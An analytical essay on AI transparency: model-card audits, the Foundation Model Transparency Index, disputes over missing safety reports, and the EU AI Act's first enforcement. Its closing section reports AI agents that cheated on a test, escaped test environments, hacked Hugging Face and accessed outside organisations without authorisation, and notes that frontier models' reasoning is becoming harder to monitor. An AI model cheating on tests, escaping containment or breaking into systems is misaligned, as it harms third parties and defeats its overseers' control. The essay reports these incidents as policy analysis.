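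About three-quarters of the 2026 cards had safety fields, but these often gave a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone had tested it or what had gone wrong. Developers also rarely disclosed in any standard way whether a model was trained on another model's outputs, so a company building on it cannot tell where its behaviors came from.

Among these 500 models, popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the documentation covered. The developer mattered much more. Meta and Google tended to write more about safety, and Alibaba's Qwen team wrote less. Liang and colleagues found fuller cards on the most popular models, but they compared those models with the whole site, including hobby projects. Once a model is popular, more detailed documentation doesn't seem to attract more users.

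A smaller audit, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards. The samples and definitions are too different to treat this as progress from the 15.4% found in 2022. Technical details were again the best-documented part. Only about 60% of the cards covered out-of-scope uses, and about 20% covered interpretability, or how well the model's outputs can be explained.

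Like the scores for the White House commitments, these audits measure disclosure. A developer that copied a paragraph about bias into the card of an untested model would score higher in a keyword search than one that tested thoroughly and published nothing.

### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators covering how they build a model, what the model is like and how people use it. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions, most recently in December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the average scores and explains how the method changed.

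| Edition | Companies | Average score | Who supplied the information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The Index team | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | The companies | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies, with the team covering the other six | Revised 100, several of them stricter |

The method could explain most of the sharp rise and later fall in companies' openness scores. In 2024 companies wrote their own reports and could include facts they had never published, which they did for 16.6 indicators on average. If each of those indicators earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, the same as in 2025.

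The 2025 edition also had harder indicators, and companies cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. The team itself prepared the first reports for Anthropic and Mistral, so those companies' lower scores partly reflect their decision not to write their own.

Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Rankings are also safer to compare across editions than scores, since every company in an edition is scored on the same indicators. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two.

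The original model card held up worst in its simplest section, which covers information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for this information in 2025. Companies usually published tests of abilities and risks, but none adequately reported how much their training data overlapped with those tests. A model that has already seen the questions can get a high score without being very capable.

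IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, and companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest. Business customers may be asking for documentation before they buy. If so, commercial pressure can get companies to document their models, though it appears to have little effect when people download a model for free.

### Late, thin and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a six-page model card three weeks later. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 UK lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the first release a "preview" and planned a fuller report for the final version. It said it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

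OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 gave about as little detail as Google's. That July, xAI released Grok 4 with no system card, according to Nolan (2025), *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

Google and OpenAI could both defend themselves because the norm never specified when a model card was due or which models needed one. In their letter, the lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, which would end the argument about whether previews count.

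Model cards from the leading American developers have since become more common. According to Campsie and colleagues, the first Grok model with an extensive card was Grok 4.6 in 2026.

Chinese AI companies still rarely publish safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that researchers could match to the model, and nine had one by launch day. The companies may have run tests privately. The count also treats every release equally, so it cannot show whether the companies documented their most capable models better than their minor ones.

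A developer can also publish a model card on time but omit information it promised to include. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to assigning each new model a risk tier in four categories. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The group alleges that the omissions violate SB 53's requirement to follow a published framework.

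OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. Its cards rated the models under the older Preparedness Framework instead of the newer one. But the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess loss of control, one of the four categories in the newer framework.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on system cards from four developers, suggests judging such cases by whether a reader can follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Risk tiers would have supplied part of that argument. Without them, readers of OpenAI's cards can see many test results but cannot tell which promised safeguards those results should have triggered.

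### Does a card or a code change what people do?

Liang's team also ran an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 fairly popular models that had no card or a very short one. Each card was roughly 600 words and took about 40 minutes to write. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, and did the same for 92 similar models that it left unchanged.

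The cards were added in two batches a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, almost exactly as much as in the comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11 to 47%), while the comparison models showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving, on 24 November that year, fell within the three weeks after each batch and would have affected the comparison models as well. With so few models, chance could explain much of the difference between the batches.

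Downloads are also an odd measure of a model card's success. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to keep people from using models in unsuitable settings, so a good card should sometimes discourage use. The experiment suggests that documentation may help a model spread, but it cannot show whether anyone chose a more suitable model or used one more safely.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer and to choose what to do in 11 situations, such as deciding how much data to collect about users. They randomly assigned about half of the participants to read the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and told this group that the company's culture was based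 on it.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. This fits Mittelstadt's objection that principles alone do little to change conduct.

However, this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers told the comparison group that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal to ethics. The experiment was also small, with 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other. It would miss a shift of 20 percentage points on an evenly split question about half the time, even before correcting for asking 11 questions. Participants also read the code only once, for a made-up employer, which is very different from working for years under a code that managers enforce.

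A side finding came from a situation resembling the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software detected official tests and reduced pollution only during them. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have written such software, but 12 of the other 44 would have. A vivid example of the consequences may teach more than a list of principles, but the study did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

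Both experiments predate the wide use of today's general-purpose models, and each measured a response within weeks at most. They test whether a document has an effect when people first see it, so they don't show how a documentation norm or an ethics code holds up over several years.

### From a norm to a legal duty

The AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice can do so on a standard form. According to The Decoder, the form covers topics such as architecture, training methods, data sources and energy use. It therefore includes much of the information that the Transparency Index found companies withholding.

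Under the *Model Documentation Form*, providers must give certain items to companies that build on their models without waiting to be asked. The AI Office and national authorities get theirs only after a request that states its legal basis and purpose, and the public does not automatically see the completed form.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's creators, as vice-chair of the group that wrote this part of the Code. But a company could complete the whole form, satisfy the AI Office and still score badly on the Index, which counts what the company makes public.

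California's SB 53 is closer to the original idea of model cards. It requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and they can put the required information in a model card or system card. The law sets a deadline and defines which models are covered, both of which were missing in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. But its compute threshold excludes most of the models on Hugging Face.

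Developers still publish model cards, though the contents have changed a great deal. Leading developers now report, often at great length, dangers that Mitchell and colleagues did not discuss in 2018, while many withhold basic facts that were part of the original template. Nearly every popular model on Hugging Face has a card, but many of these cards contain little that would help a user decide whether the model is safe for a particular job.

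This is roughly what one would expect from Coglianese and Lazer's work on required planning when nobody checks the paperwork. Researchers have proposed replacements, including a "safety card" from Chae and colleagues that would record which models a new model learned from and how its developer tested it. A better template would make omissions easier to spot, but developers faced no penalty for leaving most of the old one blank, and a voluntary replacement gives them no stronger reason to fill it in.

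## The first enforcement of the EU rules and what incidents revealed

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that withhold information the AI Act requires, whereas developers face no penalty for leaving part of a model card blank. The Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them with fines, so the four months since August are their first real test. Just before this enforcement began, AI agents from two of the companies under supervision broke into other organisations' computers.

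### What the Commission can do

Under Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the Act, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask a company to change its practices (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. The powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

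The largest fine is 3% of a company's global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The 7% figure in some news reports is the Act's ceiling for banned practices.

If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine just for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

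This power is easy to underrate. Unlike the AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute lacks it and has to rely on developers' goodwill. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic gave the institute no access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and that a few days later Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Either decision may have been reasonable, but Anthropic was free to make both.

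### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes them from the companies' side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Supervision had been very cooperative until then. In its requests, the AI Office assumed that companies had already worked out whether their models posed systemic risk, written their documentation, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

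The Commission asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that it wanted to know how these companies stop people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some providers did not get these questions because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

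The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission wrote to those that had not done so or had ignored informal inquiries. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters report, states instead that the safety questions went to more than 30 companies and the copyright questions followed later. Euractiv's version fits Mätzler's account better.

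The copyright requests were the easy part because an official can see at once that a form is missing and can send nearly the same letter to thirty companies.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, while trying to cheat on a test, had escaped a secure test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls this the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

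In a speech on 9 October, Virkkunen also mentioned loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. This is some evidence that the duty to report serious incidents works, although OpenAI also announced the breach publicly, so it had little to gain by keeping it from the regulator.

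Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and what the company had since changed in its risk assessment and its safety and security practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

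On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act apply before a model is released?

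Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers say the Act therefore does not cover them. Article 2(8) supports this view because it excludes any "research, testing or development activity" on an AI model before the model goes on the market or into service. So does Article 3(63), whose definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

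Without the exemption, a university or a start-up could face legal duties over an experiment it never meant to sell. But the exemption makes most sense if a model can do little harm to outsiders while it is still in the laboratory, which is no longer safe to assume when agents can get onto the internet on their own.

The other side can also cite the text of Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. Development mostly happens before release, so it is hard to see why lawmakers would have included the word if the Act did not apply to that stage. The duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold also supports this reading, since a model often passes the threshold months before release.

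Lawyers for the companies argue that a company becomes a provider under the Act by putting a model on the market. It may then have to account for how it handled risks during development, but on this reading it did not have to give anyone an assessment while that work was going on.

Article 2(8) also has its own exception for testing in real-world conditions, but this does not seem to help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Hugging Face's servers were real, but nobody intended these models to hack them.

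The Commission's side has not described the Act's reach consistently either.

| Who | When the duties apply | What follows for the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Some lawyers | Once a model is on the market | The Act does not cover an unreleased model's escape |
| A Commission official, quoted in October | Once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market | The Act covers the Hugging Face breach, but not the testing before it |
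| Virkkunen, in October | Throughout a model's life | Weak containment could itself break the law |

The official's position, as Punto Informatico reports it, is the most cautious extension of the law, but it fits badly with duties to assess and reduce risk, which are useful mainly before an escape. If the Act starts to apply only when a model escapes, the company can be at fault for its later conduct, such as reporting late, but hardly for a test environment that failed to contain the model.

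Virkkunen's reading gives the duties more purpose and narrows the exemption. Bloomberg's sources seem to lean towards it, since they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, an exemption for work before release would help OpenAI little. An unreleased version might not qualify either, because the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider builds from one large training run as the same model. The guidelines do not bind the courts, however, which could define a model more narrowly.

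Timing is a separate problem. OpenAI's breach came before 2 August, so the company could argue that the Commission has no power to fine it for that breach. The Commission could reply that the duties already applied to new models and only the penalty was missing. It could also avoid the argument by investigating what OpenAI has done since August.

### Thirty-six people and the companies' own definitions

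Stan reported in July that the unit using the new powers had 36 staff. Virkkunen said in a parliamentary reply, quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, that the AI Office had more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The two figures for the unit may refer to different dates or count different posts, but both are far below the 100 that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted.

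Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above the threshold included models from twelve developers. Thirty-six people would allow three per developer, and those three would have to read the developer's framework, risk assessments and system cards before they could test anything.

The AI Office has other help. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, who have since contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. They serve as advisers for two-year terms, and most have academic jobs. Mätzler reports that the Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could be especially useful to a small office, because a company's own staff are likely to know when a risk assessment lacks substance.

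The AI Office judges companies largely by the companies' own definitions, a problem that Martino Lena raises and that more staff would not solve. The Code of Practice sets out when a company must disclose something, but leaves the company a lot of room to decide what is relevant and what justification is good enough.

When OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could do dangerous tasks, for example, the model sometimes refused. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model was able but unwilling to do the task. If a model completed 30 tasks out of 100, refused 40 and failed the rest, OpenAI's method would give it a score of 70%, while a company that counted refusals as failures would report 30%. OpenAI's method is the cautious one, and the company disclosed it, but the two scores would look comparable to a regulator even though they were calculated differently.

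OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment. The Code does not specify how much loss of monitoring is acceptable, so the AI Office would have no agreed limit to cite if it challenged the decision.

Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish its own list of the points where developers make judgements like these, and have each developer state what it decided and why. This would make companies easier to compare without dictating their choices. But developers could answer with stock phrases, as happened with model cards, unless someone at the Office reads the answers critically.

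Others want the Office to check more for itself. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three campaign groups and several researchers, including Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The legal power to run evaluations already exists, so they are in effect asking for people and equipment. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

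The Office is now in much the same position as the meat inspectors who could not judge a plant's plan. Its one advantage is that an escaped agent is much easier to notice than an incomplete hazard analysis.

### What each part of the law gave the regulator

The compute threshold settled who was covered. OpenAI and Anthropic train models well above 10^25 operations, and the public dispute has been about when their duties begin, with no sign of disagreement over whether they belong in the stricter class. This spared a small office an argument that could have taken months. The threshold was not useful beyond that, because a model's training compute doesn't indicate how well its developer will contain it.

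The process duties in the Act and the Code already required OpenAI and Anthropic to have risk assessments, so the Commission could ask what the companies had changed in them. Under a law made up only of principles, the Commission would have had to start by asking whether such documents existed. However, both companies had published safety frameworks long before the summer and their agents still got out, so these documents give investigators useful evidence but don't reliably ensure safety.

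The Act's general wording helped with interpretation. The Act has no specific rule about agents escaping from tests, but its duty to assess and reduce systemic risk is broad enough to cover such an escape, much as the FSA's principle about due care was broad enough to cover Citigroup's bond trades. Virkkunen told Reuters that critics were wrong to call the rules outdated, because lawmakers had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. She is defending a law she enforces, but she has a good case about the duties.

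Her argument is weaker on the Act's scope. The distinction between a model in development and a model on the market is the part of the law under most strain, because it suits products that do harm only after someone buys them. The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, but it cannot rewrite the research exemption that way. If the courts side with the companies, Parliament and the Council will have to amend the Act to close the gap.

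Four months is too short to tell whether enforcement works. The Commission has announced no fine under these rules, and no court has ruled on the exemption. The two test cases also involve companies that signed the Code and disclosed their own incidents, so they provide little evidence of how enforcement would work on a company that preferred not to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic may have tightened their test environments since the summer, but they had reasons to do so regardless of the Commission's questions, and the Commission has not published the replies that might show what those questions changed.
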